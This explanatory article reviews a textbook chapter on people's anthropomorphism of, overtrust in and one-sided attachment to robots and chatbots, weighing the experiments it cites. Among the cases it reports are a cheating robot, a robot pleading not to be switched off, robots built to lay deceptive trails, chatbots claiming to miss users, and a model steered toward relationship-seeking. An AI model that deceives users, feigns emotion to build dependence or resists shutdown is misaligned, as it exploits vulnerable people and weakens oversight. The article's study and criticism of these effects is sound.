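# Christoph Bartneck's Textbook Chapter on the Psychology of AI: Anthropomorphism and Attachment to Robots

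## The book, its authors and the chapter's argument

"Psychological Aspects of AI" is a six-page textbook chapter on how people respond to robots and other systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). It is the seventh of twelve chapters in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*, a short book that Springer published in August 2020 with a copyright date of 2021. Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues (2021) argue that people attribute desires and feelings to machines that have none, grow attached to them and trust them too much. Whoever controls such a machine can then use that attachment and trust to influence people, for good or bad purposes.

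The harms in chapter 7 start with the user, while most of the harms in the book start with something a machine does, such as a car crashing or a weapon hitting the wrong target. A robot can work exactly as its engineers intended and still leave its owner lonelier or easier to exploit because of what the owner believes about it, which is why a book on ethics needs some psychology. Chapters 8 and 9 both refer back to this account, chapter 8 to explain why companies want personal data for advertising and sales, and chapter 9 to discuss sex robots.

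Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, wishes or intentions, to something that is not human. A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or displays of emotion. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other. Elsewhere in the book the authors distinguish robots, which have a physical body and act in the real world, from AI agents, which are typically software, but in chapter 7 they treat the two together. Most of the experiments they cite there used robots, so whether the findings hold for software that only talks is a separate question.

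### How the book came about

The four authors wrote the book between 2 and 6 February 2019 at the National University of Singapore in a "book sprint", an intensive writing workshop with a facilitator. The European Union project EPIC funded the work. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, EPIC aimed for closer cooperation in information and communication technology between Europe and Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. Bartneck's earlier textbook, *Human-Robot Interaction*, also started with a five-day sprint, after which he and his co-authors spent another year on the manuscript, according to the University of Canterbury's *NZ researchers lead new international book on human-robot interaction*.

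Christoph Bartneck has a background in industrial design and human-computer interaction, and studies how anthropomorphism affects human-robot interaction at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Christoph Lütge holds a chair in business ethics at the Technical University of Munich, where he became director of a new institute for ethics in AI in 2019. Alan Wagner, of Pennsylvania State University, works on robots that can reason about trust and recognise situations that justify deception. Sean Welsh worked as a software engineer before taking a doctorate in philosophy. The chapter has no separate byline, so all four are responsible for its claims, though its subject is closest to Bartneck's and Wagner's research.

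They wrote for university students, policy makers and professionals, and they assume no technical, legal or philosophical training. Anyone can download the book for free, as Bartneck announced in *New Book Available* (2020). Each subject chapter ends with discussion questions and suggestions for further reading. In one exercise after chapter 7, readers list topics they would rather discuss with an AI than with a human being. Springer's series allows only 50 to 125 pages per volume, so most studies in chapter 7 get a sentence or two, with no sample sizes. Readers have to look up the original papers to judge how strong the evidence is.

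A German edition, *Ethik in KI und Robotik* (Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues, 2019), came out ten months before the English one. Its chapter 6 covers the psychology under the same three main headings: anthropomorphism, persuasion and one-sided attachment. The outline of the argument therefore predates the widespread public use of chatbots built on large language models. The chapter mostly discusses robots, along with car navigation devices and Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

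Reviews of the book have been mostly positive. *Review of An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2025), from Lviv Polytechnic National University in Ukraine, recommends it as an excellent basis for further study. Højme (2026), in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI (Five Years Later)*, also recommends it to laypeople, students and scholars, but thinks it needs revision. He disputes one claim outright, the statement in chapter 9 that robotic replacement parts raise no ethical dilemma when they restore a lost function. The section on persuasion in chapter 7 is first on his list of parts to revise or expand.

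The number of people who teach from the book is harder to establish. AI4Europe, a European AI platform, includes it in its education catalogue, and Texas A&M International University lists it among its open educational resources. These listings help teachers find the book, but they are weaker evidence of its use in teaching than a course syllabus that includes it.

### The argument, step by step

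The argument begins with the observation that people treat computers and robots as social actors, being polite to them and applying social norms to them. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass named this effect the Media Equation in 1996. Bartneck and colleagues hold that people look for social signals and read a motive into even the slightest behaviour. Users will therefore find such signals in a robot even if its engineers did not intend any.

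The authors give two explanations for this habit that are hard to reconcile. The chapter's introduction attributes it to ignorance, saying that people who are "unfamiliar with the internal states of machines" assume that these states resemble their own. A paragraph later, the authors call the habit "arguably hard-wired into our minds" and suggest that it might have an evolutionary basis. Teaching people how robots work should weaken the habit if it comes from ignorance, but will achieve less if it is innate, which leaves more of the responsibility with designers. The authors' recommendations mostly assume that it is innate. Their example of military bomb-disposal teams also fits that explanation, because the teams anthropomorphised robots that they worked with daily and presumably understood fairly well.

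The authors think the habit leads to two errors. The first is misplaced feeling, where a user comes to like a social robot and mistakes this for friendship. The second is misplaced trust, or overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. As examples of overtrust, they cite drivers who follow their navigation devices into dangerous or illegal places, and an experiment in which people followed an obviously incompetent robot during a fire evacuation.

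People can overtrust a machine without anthropomorphizing it. The authors trace overtrust partly to computers' reputation for honesty, and they observe that computers rarely make mistakes in calculation, although this does not make their decisions smart or even meaningful. A driver can trust a navigation device because of that reputation without imagining that it has feelings or wishes. Trust in a friend is different, but the chapter covers both under one heading. The distinction matters when the authors discuss persuasion, because there they have friendship in mind.

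With repeated contact, a person's feelings for a machine can develop into a relationship. The authors call this unidirectional emotional bonding, an attachment in which only the person feels anything. They expect such bonds to do some harm in themselves, by making people lonelier and by accustoming them to companions who never tire or lose patience. The bonds also matter to the larger argument because they give the machine influence over the person.

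The authors base their case for that influence on an analogy with human friends. Friends and family can persuade people more easily than a car salesperson can, partly because friends know their motives, goals and quirks. Two people who spend time together also pick up each other's mannerisms and ways of speaking. As they become less uncertain about each other, their trust grows, and the authors regard trust as the key to successful persuasion. If a robot can fill the role of a friend, it should gain some of a friend's power to persuade.

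The authors add that an AI system might also have a source of power that few friends have, such as access to a person's Facebook profile, driving record or credit standing. They imagine a robotic car salesperson who knows everything about the customer and uses facial expressions too slight to notice. They fear that people would lose autonomy, the ability to make up their own minds about what to do.

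Friendship and data are separate means of influence, and data can work without any bond. In an example from Chapter 8, the German online retailer Otto cut its cost per click by 38% through highly targeted advertisements. The psychological argument is therefore needed only for whatever influence a machine gains beyond that of a well-informed advertiser. The authors do not say how large this additional influence is, though it is probably the most important quantity in the argument.

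Højme finds the discussion of persuasion clear but too short. He would connect it to "neurorights", a family of proposed rights that protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and the continuity of a person's identity. Scholars had been debating these rights since 2017, so the book's age alone does not explain the omission. The connection would help with a gap in the chapter, where the authors write that persuasion by machines "could be ethically questionable" but offer no test for telling acceptable influence from manipulation. Such a test would be useful for the robotic weight-loss coaches they discuss in Chapter 9, which ask people about their eating habits and remind them to exercise. A person may want that help, but the authors still worry about autonomy, particularly if the designers structure the conversations in whatever way is known to influence people most.

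The authors become less confident as the argument proceeds. They write that people "will attribute" desires and feelings to machines, but only that people "might" have misplaced feelings or too much trust, and that robots and AIs "might be able" to manipulate people with big data. They mention "weaponised" AI that exploits people only as a worst case. Grading the claims this way is sensible, and it means that even strong evidence for anthropomorphism does not establish the danger of manipulation.

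### What the authors recommend

Users will perceive social signals whether or not anyone intended them, so the authors hold a system's creators responsible for carefully designing its physical features and social behaviour. They stress this duty for vulnerable users, meaning children, older adults and people with cognitive or physical impairments. They also want machines that can detect and follow social norms. For instance, a robot about to enter a bedroom should knock, listen for a reply and interpret it correctly, even if it is only a grunt.

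These two demands conflict. A robot that knocks and understands the answer is better company than one that barges in, but by the authors' reasoning it will also attract more misplaced feeling. Careful design for a person with dementia might call for fewer social cues or more, and the chapter offers no way to decide. In chapter 9 the authors discuss a practical example, Paro, a robot that its developers intended to relieve loneliness among older adults. They report the concern that patients with dementia may not realise Paro is a robot even after being told, then remark that many would consider the benefits clearly greater than the concerns. That is a more relaxed attitude than chapter 7 would lead one to expect.

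The authors recommend that robots counter overtrust by tracking how certain their results are and communicating this to users "in a meaningful way". They do not specify what counts as meaningful, which probably depends on the user. In chapter 9 they describe work by Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), who found that computer aids for reading mammograms helped less experienced readers and hindered more experienced ones. Showing every user the same confidence display might likewise help some and hinder others.

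The last recommendation is public scrutiny and review of large corporations with access to psychological data, which the authors call essential. They fear that these companies could exploit "unsophisticated people", who may be as unaware of the persuasive power of AI as the public once was of subliminal advertising. They name no regulator, propose no law, and leave open who should control this persuasive power. Advertisers might buy it at auction, or users might set the goals themselves, for example to break a bad habit.

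The chapter covers deception and sex robots only briefly. Section 7.1 has a few sentences on deception, where the authors suggest that robots might not need to be perfectly honest, since white lies are common between people. They do not reconcile this with their advice, a page later, that robots should be open about their uncertainty. Section 7.3 has one paragraph on sex robots, about unrealistic expectations of partners, and the book's main discussion of them is in section 9.5.

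The chapter reports no new experiments, so its case depends on the twenty works cited in its text. Five of these have at least one of the book's authors as a co-author: Złotowski and colleagues (2015), Ogawa and colleagues (2009), Brandstetter and colleagues (2017), Brandstetter and Bartneck (2017) and Robinette and colleagues (2016). Three of the five appear in the section on persuasion, which cites only five works, so the part of the argument with the most serious consequences relies most on the authors' own research. Researchers commonly cite their own work, and this is hard to avoid in a small field.

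## Why people attribute minds to robots, and when robots deceive

People see minds in things on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a box with a door. They asked a first group of 34 to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others told stories about characters who chased, fought or hid from each other. The shapes have no faces or limbs, so the students must have responded to the movement. A shape that turns without any visible push and keeps following another looks as if it wants something. The chapter cites the film to support its warning about unintended social signals.

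### From cue to attribution

Reeves and Nass extended the idea from moving shapes to computers. With their colleagues, they repeated experiments on how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered on a second computer or on paper, much as people soften criticism of a colleague who asks for it in person. In another, participants did more work for a computer that had helped them well than for one that had helped them badly.

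These participants were experienced computer users, and they denied they would ever be polite to a machine. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon (2000) concluded that people apply social rules automatically, without considering what they are dealing with. Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation, taking the word to mean a sincere belief that the computer has human qualities. The chapter uses the word for both the automatic behaviour and the belief.

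The behaviour may fade as a technology becomes familiar. Evelien Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, repeated an early Media Equation experiment and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer like a human. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", another name for the Media Equation theory.) She suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. Her result does not refute the chapter, because robots give off many more social cues than a desktop computer, but an innate response should not vanish within a generation.

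The chapter calls anthropomorphism "arguably hard-wired", citing *Anthropomorphism* (Złotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015), a review that Bartneck co-wrote. The review is more cautious and presents the evolutionary account as speculation. In that account, early humans who read ambiguous shapes as faces or bodies may have survived better because they found allies and avoided predators. This might explain where the habit came from, but not why the same person anthropomorphises one machine and not another.

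Złotowski and colleagues explain why people anthropomorphise robots using a three-factor theory by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. People know far more about humans than about any other agent, so they use this knowledge to explain an unfamiliar machine until they understand it better. They also anthropomorphise more when they want to understand or predict what the machine will do, and when they lack human company. Someone whose robot vacuum cleaner keeps stopping at a doorway might say that it is afraid of the step. According to the theory, this is more likely if the owner knows nothing about the sensors, needs to know what the machine will do next, or is lonely. The chapter does not mention the theory, although it would have helped to identify which users are most at risk.

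### What the experiments measured

Short and colleagues (2010) tested whether a robot's behavior affects how much of a mind people see in it. Participants played rock, paper, scissors against a humanoid robot that played fairly, declared itself the winner of rounds it had lost, or changed its gesture to win. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people talked more to the cheating robots and saw more agency in them, meaning a capacity to act on their own intentions. The effect was greater when the robot changed its gesture than when it only announced a false result.

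The chapter cites this experiment shortly after stating that "naive humans tend to believe that the robot does in fact have emotions", but a follow-up suggests that the experiment does not support that statement. Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people play 30 rounds each. In two of the middle rounds, an operator made the robot cheat, swear, insult the player or, for the control group, stretch its hand. Players who met the cheating robot spoke on average 35% of all their words in those two rounds, against 7% in the control group. In written answers afterwards, they were also more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent and as having beliefs, intentions or desires. The researchers found no significant difference in how often players described it as having emotions. With 20 people in each group, they could have missed a small effect, but the evidence from cheating concerns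 whether people think a robot intends to win, not whether they think it can feel.

Kahn and colleagues (2012) examined whether people blame a robot. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, Robovie. At the end, it misjudged their score in a game and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. On the whole, they blamed it more than they would have blamed a vending machine but less than they would a person. The chapter reports only that people hold the robot morally accountable, and omits both the third of participants who did not and the intermediate degree of blame.

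The chapter does not cite Bartneck's own experiment on switching off a robot, which would have fitted it well. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a small robot with a movable cat's face. The robot gave good or bad advice, in an agreeable or a disagreeable manner. Participants had been told that switching it off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When they were instructed to switch it off, a hidden experimenter made the robot plead to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial.

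The researchers excluded 11 of the 49 recruits from the analysis because of a software error or irregularities in the procedure. The remaining 38 all switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been both intelligent and agreeable, 11.8 seconds when it had been neither, and about 15 and 18 seconds for the two mixed versions. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and the researchers advise great care in interpreting the results. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* later stated that an observing scientist had forced participants to comply. According to the original paper, participants were alone with the robot and free to leave it on.

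The researchers infer that people hesitated because the robot seemed alive to them. They report no direct measure of this, and the hesitation could have other causes. The timing began with the instruction, so it included any time participants spent listening to the pleas. People also hesitate before deleting a file they can never recover. The best evidence for a social reaction is that participants argued with the robot and apologised to it, as Bartneck recalled in a 2013 report on the radio station KAZU.

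A later experiment with 85 people partly confirmed this. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let participants choose whether to switch a robot off, and more of them left it on when it objected. But people hesitated longest over an objecting robot that had earlier behaved like a machine, which the researchers had not expected. In Bartneck's experiment, people had taken longer to switch off the agreeable robot. Surprise may therefore explain some of the hesitation, since a plea is odder from a machine that has shown no social behaviour before.

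### Reacting and believing

Alan Turing's experience suggests a way to reconcile the chapter's two explanations of anthropomorphism, ignorance and an innate habit. In 1948 Turing described playing chess against a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand with pencil and paper. As Złotowski and colleagues note, he wrote that it gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". Turing had this feeling even though he understood the procedure completely. He also made clear that his talk of "pain" and "pleasure" in machines did not presuppose that they had feelings.

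Turing's knowledge determined what he believed but did not change his immediate reaction. Złotowski similarly suggests in *The role of anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* that anthropomorphism may result from more than one process. If people have a fast reaction that is largely innate and a slower judgement that depends on what they know, each of the chapter's explanations is right about one of them. Education would then change people's opinions about robots more than their behaviour towards them. Expertise does not always stop people from believing that a machine has a mind, however. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly declared the company's language model LaMDA a sentient person, a case Nyholm (2023) discusses in *Social Robots and Society*.

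The difference between reacting and believing also affects how to interpret participants' answers in the experiments. A participant who writes that the robot "rigged the game" may mean it literally or may just be using the most convenient words. Złotowski and colleagues compare such non-literal language to the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, which everyone understands to be about a story. Someone who ticks "happy" on a questionnaire about a robot's face might mean only that a human with that expression would be happy.

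Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that the separation can be so clean. He argues that attributing a wish to a robot already means believing something about it, though the belief may be about a fiction or the robot's program. He observes that researchers in human-robot interaction rarely ask participants explicitly whether they think a robot's mental states are real. Without that question, researchers cannot tell how many participants are mistaken and how many are pretending.

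Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI system was already sentient. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that 67% of 300 Americans attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the 67% includes everyone who did not rule consciousness out completely. A large minority seems to literally believe that AI is sentient. Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. This counts against the view that people make this mistake because they are unfamiliar with AI, unless using a chatbot teaches them little about how it works.

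### White lies and displays of emotion

A robot with a smiling face is less clearly deceptive if most users know that it feels nothing. The chapter's comparison with white lies does not settle the question. A guest who falsely claims to have enjoyed a dinner misleads the host only about the guest's opinion, whereas designers who make a robot claim to have enjoyed an evening mislead anyone who believes it about what kind of thing the robot is.

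*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher John Danaher. Danaher considers a robot's false statement about the outside world ethically no different from a human lie. A robot may also appear to have a capacity it lacks, such as affection, or hide one it has. He thinks hidden capacities are the most serious problem and calls their use betrayal, as when a robot turns its painted eyes away but keeps filming through a concealed camera. He worries less about pretended capacities, because a person who overestimates a robot will at most be too cautious. Berzuk and colleagues reply that such a person may also trust it too much. Their objection matters for the chapter's argument that the danger comes from people taking a machine for a friend.

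Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey take a stricter position. They consider it deceptive to create the illusion that a robot has mental states, even unintentionally, because people end up with a false belief. They also argue that older people lose dignity if they treat robotic babies or animals as living beings. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow similarly argue that a care robot could satisfy people's wish to be cared about only if they were deluded, because a robot cannot care about them. They object to this because they think people have a duty to see the world as it is.

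Tom Sorell and Heather Draper answer with a narrower definition, under which a robot deceives only if its design misleads people into believing it is a real human or animal. Someone who knows it is a machine and enjoys its company anyway is no more deceived than a theatre audience. Others compare care robots with nurses, whose patients want reliable kindness and do not insist that each smile express a feeling. These replies work well for users who can set the pretence aside when they need to, but less well for someone who knows the robot is a machine and still acts as if it had feelings, for example by buying something to please it.

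Alan Wagner, who co-wrote the chapter, has deliberately built deception into robots. He and Ronald Arkin tested their methods at the Georgia Institute of Technology with two robots playing hide-and-seek. Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart* describes 20 trials in which one robot knocked over coloured markers on its way to a hiding place and then changed direction, leaving a false trail for the other. No human was the target, so the trials didn't test how people respond. In later work on spoken lies, Wagner counted a lie as deceptive only if the speaker was also in conflict with the listener. By that standard a kindly white lie is not deceptive, which fits the chapter's relaxed tone. A robot has no interests of its own, though, so the relevant conflict is between the user and the company that profits from the robot.

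### Paro and people with dementia

The theatre comparison is hardest to apply to people with dementia, who may forget that they are watching a performance. Paro, a robot baby seal, coos, blinks and moves its head and flippers when someone strokes it or speaks to it. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies of Paro and other robots, with 558 participants in all. Only seven studies described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. In four they clearly introduced it as a robot, in two they left open what it was, and in one they treated it like a human baby. None reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

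In a hospital study in the review, a staff member told a patient, Max, that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. At another point, staff told him that Paro seemed to like him. When it cooed and looked at him, he cheered, "Yes, you like me." Staff had accurately told Max what Paro was, but had also encouraged him to believe something false. Another patient in the study told Paro "I love you" and, while scratching its tummy, remarked on its batteries. In a different study, some people with mild dementia chose to regard Paro as a real seal though they knew it was a robot. Carers of people with other robotic pets reported that those people's beliefs changed from day to day, or whenever the robot moved.

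Wang and colleagues conclude that attributing feelings to a robot is not in itself a sign of deception, since people without dementia do it too. They see a problem when a quick impression produces a false belief that slower reasoning does not correct. Even then, they would permit using a robot if the benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, though they leave open who should decide. They recommend that carers check how clear-headed the person with dementia is that day, mention what the robot can do when introducing it, and go along with a false belief without encouraging it.

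The review gives only limited support to the book's favourable remarks about Paro. The studies mostly describe participants as calmer, happier and more talkative, but only nine measured such changes quantitatively, and none of the statistically significant improvements involved Paro. The reviewers chose studies for what they reported about perception, so the review is not a fair test of whether Paro works. Some people also became distressed when a robotic cat miaowed and they could not work out what it needed. A carer who plays along with the illusion has to accept that the person may worry about the animal as well as enjoy it.

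### Whether telling users is enough

Lawmakers have started to require disclosure from operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

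These rules deal with deception in Sorell and Draper's sense, which is a mistake about whether the other party is human. Most people who download a companion app already know that it isn't. The Sharkeys object to simulated feelings, and a chatbot can display the required notice and then tell users that it missed them. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) base a scale on this difference in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. At level 0 a machine makes no claim to be humanlike. At level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is only a machine. At level 2 it speaks as though it had aims of its own, and at level 3 it claims emotions or a lasting self.

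Babel and colleagues want level 1 to be the standard for most applications. They would allow level 3 only in extreme cases, such as a chatbot that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". They concede that a tutor or companion that keeps denying it has a mind may not do its job well. A company that sells companionship therefore has a commercial reason to choose a higher level, and the notices in New York and California do not prevent this.

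Berzuk and colleagues doubt that even full disclosure would produce informed consent, the standard that doctors and researchers must meet before they treat or study someone. It requires people to understand the information and be free to act on it. A social robot can trigger reactions that persist even when people know what it is. Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants knew they could abandon a tedious task at any time, yet almost half obeyed when a robot urged them to continue. Some said they obeyed partly because they knew it was a machine and thought it could not respond to anything unexpected.

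The paper is a legal and ethical argument and does not include a test of any disclosure. It advises being as open as possible about the pretence and limiting it to matters that have little bearing on the user's decision to consent. It also compares robot makers to bars, which in Canadian law owe a duty of care to customers who drink too much, because a bar profits from the drinking that puts them at risk. The comparison gives a reason why the responsibility that the chapter places on a robot's creators should continue after the user has read the notice.

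## One-sided attachment and sex robots

The idea of unidirectional emotional bonding, in which the person feels affection and the machine at most displays it, comes from Matthias Scheutz's *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. He observed that even simple household robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the robot dog Aibo, can learn from experience and decide what to do next, which leads people to credit them with some agency. Human emotions evolved among partners who returned them, and Scheutz argues that a robot can trigger the same emotions without returning them.

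People can form one-sided attachments to robots even when the designers did not intend it. The Roomba was built to clean floors, yet 21 of the 30 owners whom Sung and colleagues interviewed in 2007 had named theirs. An article from Utrecht University retells a *Washington Post* story about a colonel who stopped the test of a burned, crippled military robot and called the test inhumane.

Scheutz worries most about exploitation. He imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it recommend products to an owner who is fond of it. Empathy or guilt would usually stop a human friend from doing this, but the robot has neither. He proposes building robots with emotional mechanisms of their own, so that they could have feelings about themselves and others. The bond would no longer be one-sided if this worked, but engineers might instead end up with a robot that displays emotion more convincingly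 and still feels nothing. Scheutz later co-wrote a more balanced paper, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), on ways to keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the risks.

The chapter claims that people form one-sided bonds with robots and that these bonds do harm, but nearly all of its evidence concerns the first claim.

### Soldiers and their robots

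The chapter gives the example of a group of soldiers in Iraq who held a funeral for their robot and created a medal for it, citing *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (2012), a doctoral dissertation by US Army officer Michael Kolb. Kolb expected soldiers to bond with their robots and combat to strengthen the bond. In September 2011 he advertised an online questionnaire on the Army's web portal, and more than 500 soldiers who had worked with robots answered it.

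Of the respondents, 34% had named their robot, 6% had given it a rank and 7% had awarded it a medal or badge. Only 16 people had done all three. When Kolb asked how they would feel if they lost the robot in combat, 40% chose "not sorry at all" and 11% chose "very sad" or "extremely sad". By comparison, 84% said they would be very sad or devastated if their favourite human teammate were wounded. Kolb concluded that soldiers had "little to no proclivity to bond" with their robots, in or out of combat. The chapter cites his dissertation for an anecdote about attachment but leaves out this finding.

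The same answers could also suggest some attachment. Six in ten robot users would have been at least slightly sad to lose their robot, although some may have been thinking of it as useful equipment. Combat also seems to strengthen attachment. Among robot users who had come under attack more than five times, 45% had named their robot and 14% had decorated it, compared with 23% and 1% of those who had never used one in combat. One soldier wrote that he owed his life to around 30 robots that bombs had hit in his place. He found the "death" of each one sad but also "a happy event", because no one on his team had died.

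Kolb's measures are rough. A name alone is weak evidence of a bond, because more than half of his respondents had named a car, truck, boat or weapon. Soldiers can also award a medal as a joke. The respondents were volunteers, and most of the robot users worked mainly with drones. Those who worked with ground robots, which include the bomb-disposal machines in the chapter's examples, were more likely to have named them (42% against 26%).

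Stories of robot funerals also circulated outside the dissertation. Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* reports military technology writer P. W. Singer's account of teams that gave their robots promotions, Purple Hearts and even a military funeral. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* quotes a more detailed version from a pseudonymous Reddit comment, in which soldiers at Taji gave a lost robot a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a burial with a 21-gun salute, and "some people got upset about it". (Taji is a base near Baghdad, not in Tajikistan as the magazine states.) Such ceremonies probably did take place, but they are weak evidence of how soldiers usually treat robots.

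Julie Carpenter's interviews with 23 members of American bomb-disposal teams give a better idea of what the attachment is like. According to her description, quoted in Harper's, they said they were angry about a disabled robot because it was an important tool, then added "poor little guy". Kolb had asked soldiers to choose between treating a robot as equipment and treating it as a member of the team, and 64% chose equipment. Carpenter's interviews suggest that the same person can treat a robot as both.

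It is less clear whether such feelings change what soldiers do. Carpenter's interviewees denied that attachment affected their work, but she argued that it will affect anyone's decisions. In one of Singer's stories, a soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. He may have been fond of it, or wanted to avoid approaching the next bomb himself. Most of Kolb's respondents would have sacrificed a robot without hesitation to save a human life.

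### Giving care and receiving it

Carpenter thinks that maintenance strengthens the attachment, because an operator who cleans sand out of a robot is in a kind of caregiving role. The chapter's one experiment on caregiving suggests the opposite. In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction* (Kim, Park and Sundar, 2013), 60 college students each met a small humanoid robot, Nao, in a staged eye examination. Each student played either the eye doctor or the patient, and Nao played the other role. According to Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler in popularity contest*, the student doctors helped Nao calibrate its eyes, while the student patients received suggestions for improving their vision.

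The students whom Nao had examined had a higher opinion of the robot. The researchers attributed this to two perceptions. Students who felt they benefited from the relationship were more satisfied with it and trusted the robot more. Students who felt more strongly that they were with a social partner rated the robot as more humanlike and more intelligent.

The chapter reports the direction of the result correctly but concludes too much from it when it says that people bond with robots even when "the person [is] providing all of the emotion". In this experiment the robot at least appeared to give something, and the students who gave care to it instead liked it less. A questionnaire after a single meeting also measures a first impression rather than a bond. Sundar and his colleagues planned to test the finding in places where care robots were already in use.

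The evidence shows that some people become attached to robots, including robots not designed for companionship. It doesn't support the chapter's statement that people "tend to" form such bonds, at least not for soldiers.

### The flirt lines

The chapter relies on an argument and a story for its claim that these bonds do harm. The argument, for which it cites Scheutz, is that a one-sided relationship may lead to more loneliness. Scheutz doesn't mention loneliness in his abstract, although he warns there that robots could damage or even destroy human societies. A reader can easily supply the reasoning, which is that time with a machine replaces time with people, and the machine cannot give back what a friend would.

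The story concerns telephone flirt lines in the late 1990s. Phone companies matched men and women at random, but more men than women called. The companies hired women to make up the difference and paid them according to how long they kept the men on the line. The women became very good at talking to men. When an ordinary woman called, the men often lost interest because she lacked their skill. The paid talkers always had some reason not to meet, so the men got no dates and the companies made money. The authors fear that AI companions will similarly be so much fun that human company seems dull.

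They give no source for the story. To confirm it, a researcher would need call records showing that men hung up on ordinary women sooner after talking to professionals than before. Even then, the reason might be that men who wanted a date gave up on the service, leaving those who only wanted to chat. If men were matched at random, so that chance decided who reached a professional first, a later difference in their patience with ordinary callers would be good evidence of the effect. The researcher would also have to find out whether the men became less interested in women they met elsewhere.

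The analogy is also weak because the paid talkers were human and could have returned a caller's affection. The harm came from a company that paid them for long calls and let customers believe a date was possible, not from a partner's inability to feel. A companion app that earns more when users stay longer has a similar incentive, but most of its users know they won't meet anyone.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

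Chatbots have made the claim about loneliness much easier to test. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice mode or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

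Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This fits the chapter's account, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and they were mixed. Voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

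*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included such a comparison. For ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or in their relationships with others. People who wanted social connection more saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater influence on their interactions with family and friends. However, ten minutes a day is little exposure, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

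In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which talking with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of use. This result is compatible with the other two, because a person can feel less lonely after each conversation without becoming less lonely overall.

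*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the bond itself. The researchers varied how relationship-seeking a language model's behaviour was and ran trials with more than 3,500 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI company in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. These findings differ from the concern in the chapter that idealised company becomes "too much fun", because attachment grew while enjoyment faded.

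Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots have less encouraging results. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to seek companionship there, so the survey cannot separate the chatbot's effects from the reasons people turned to it.

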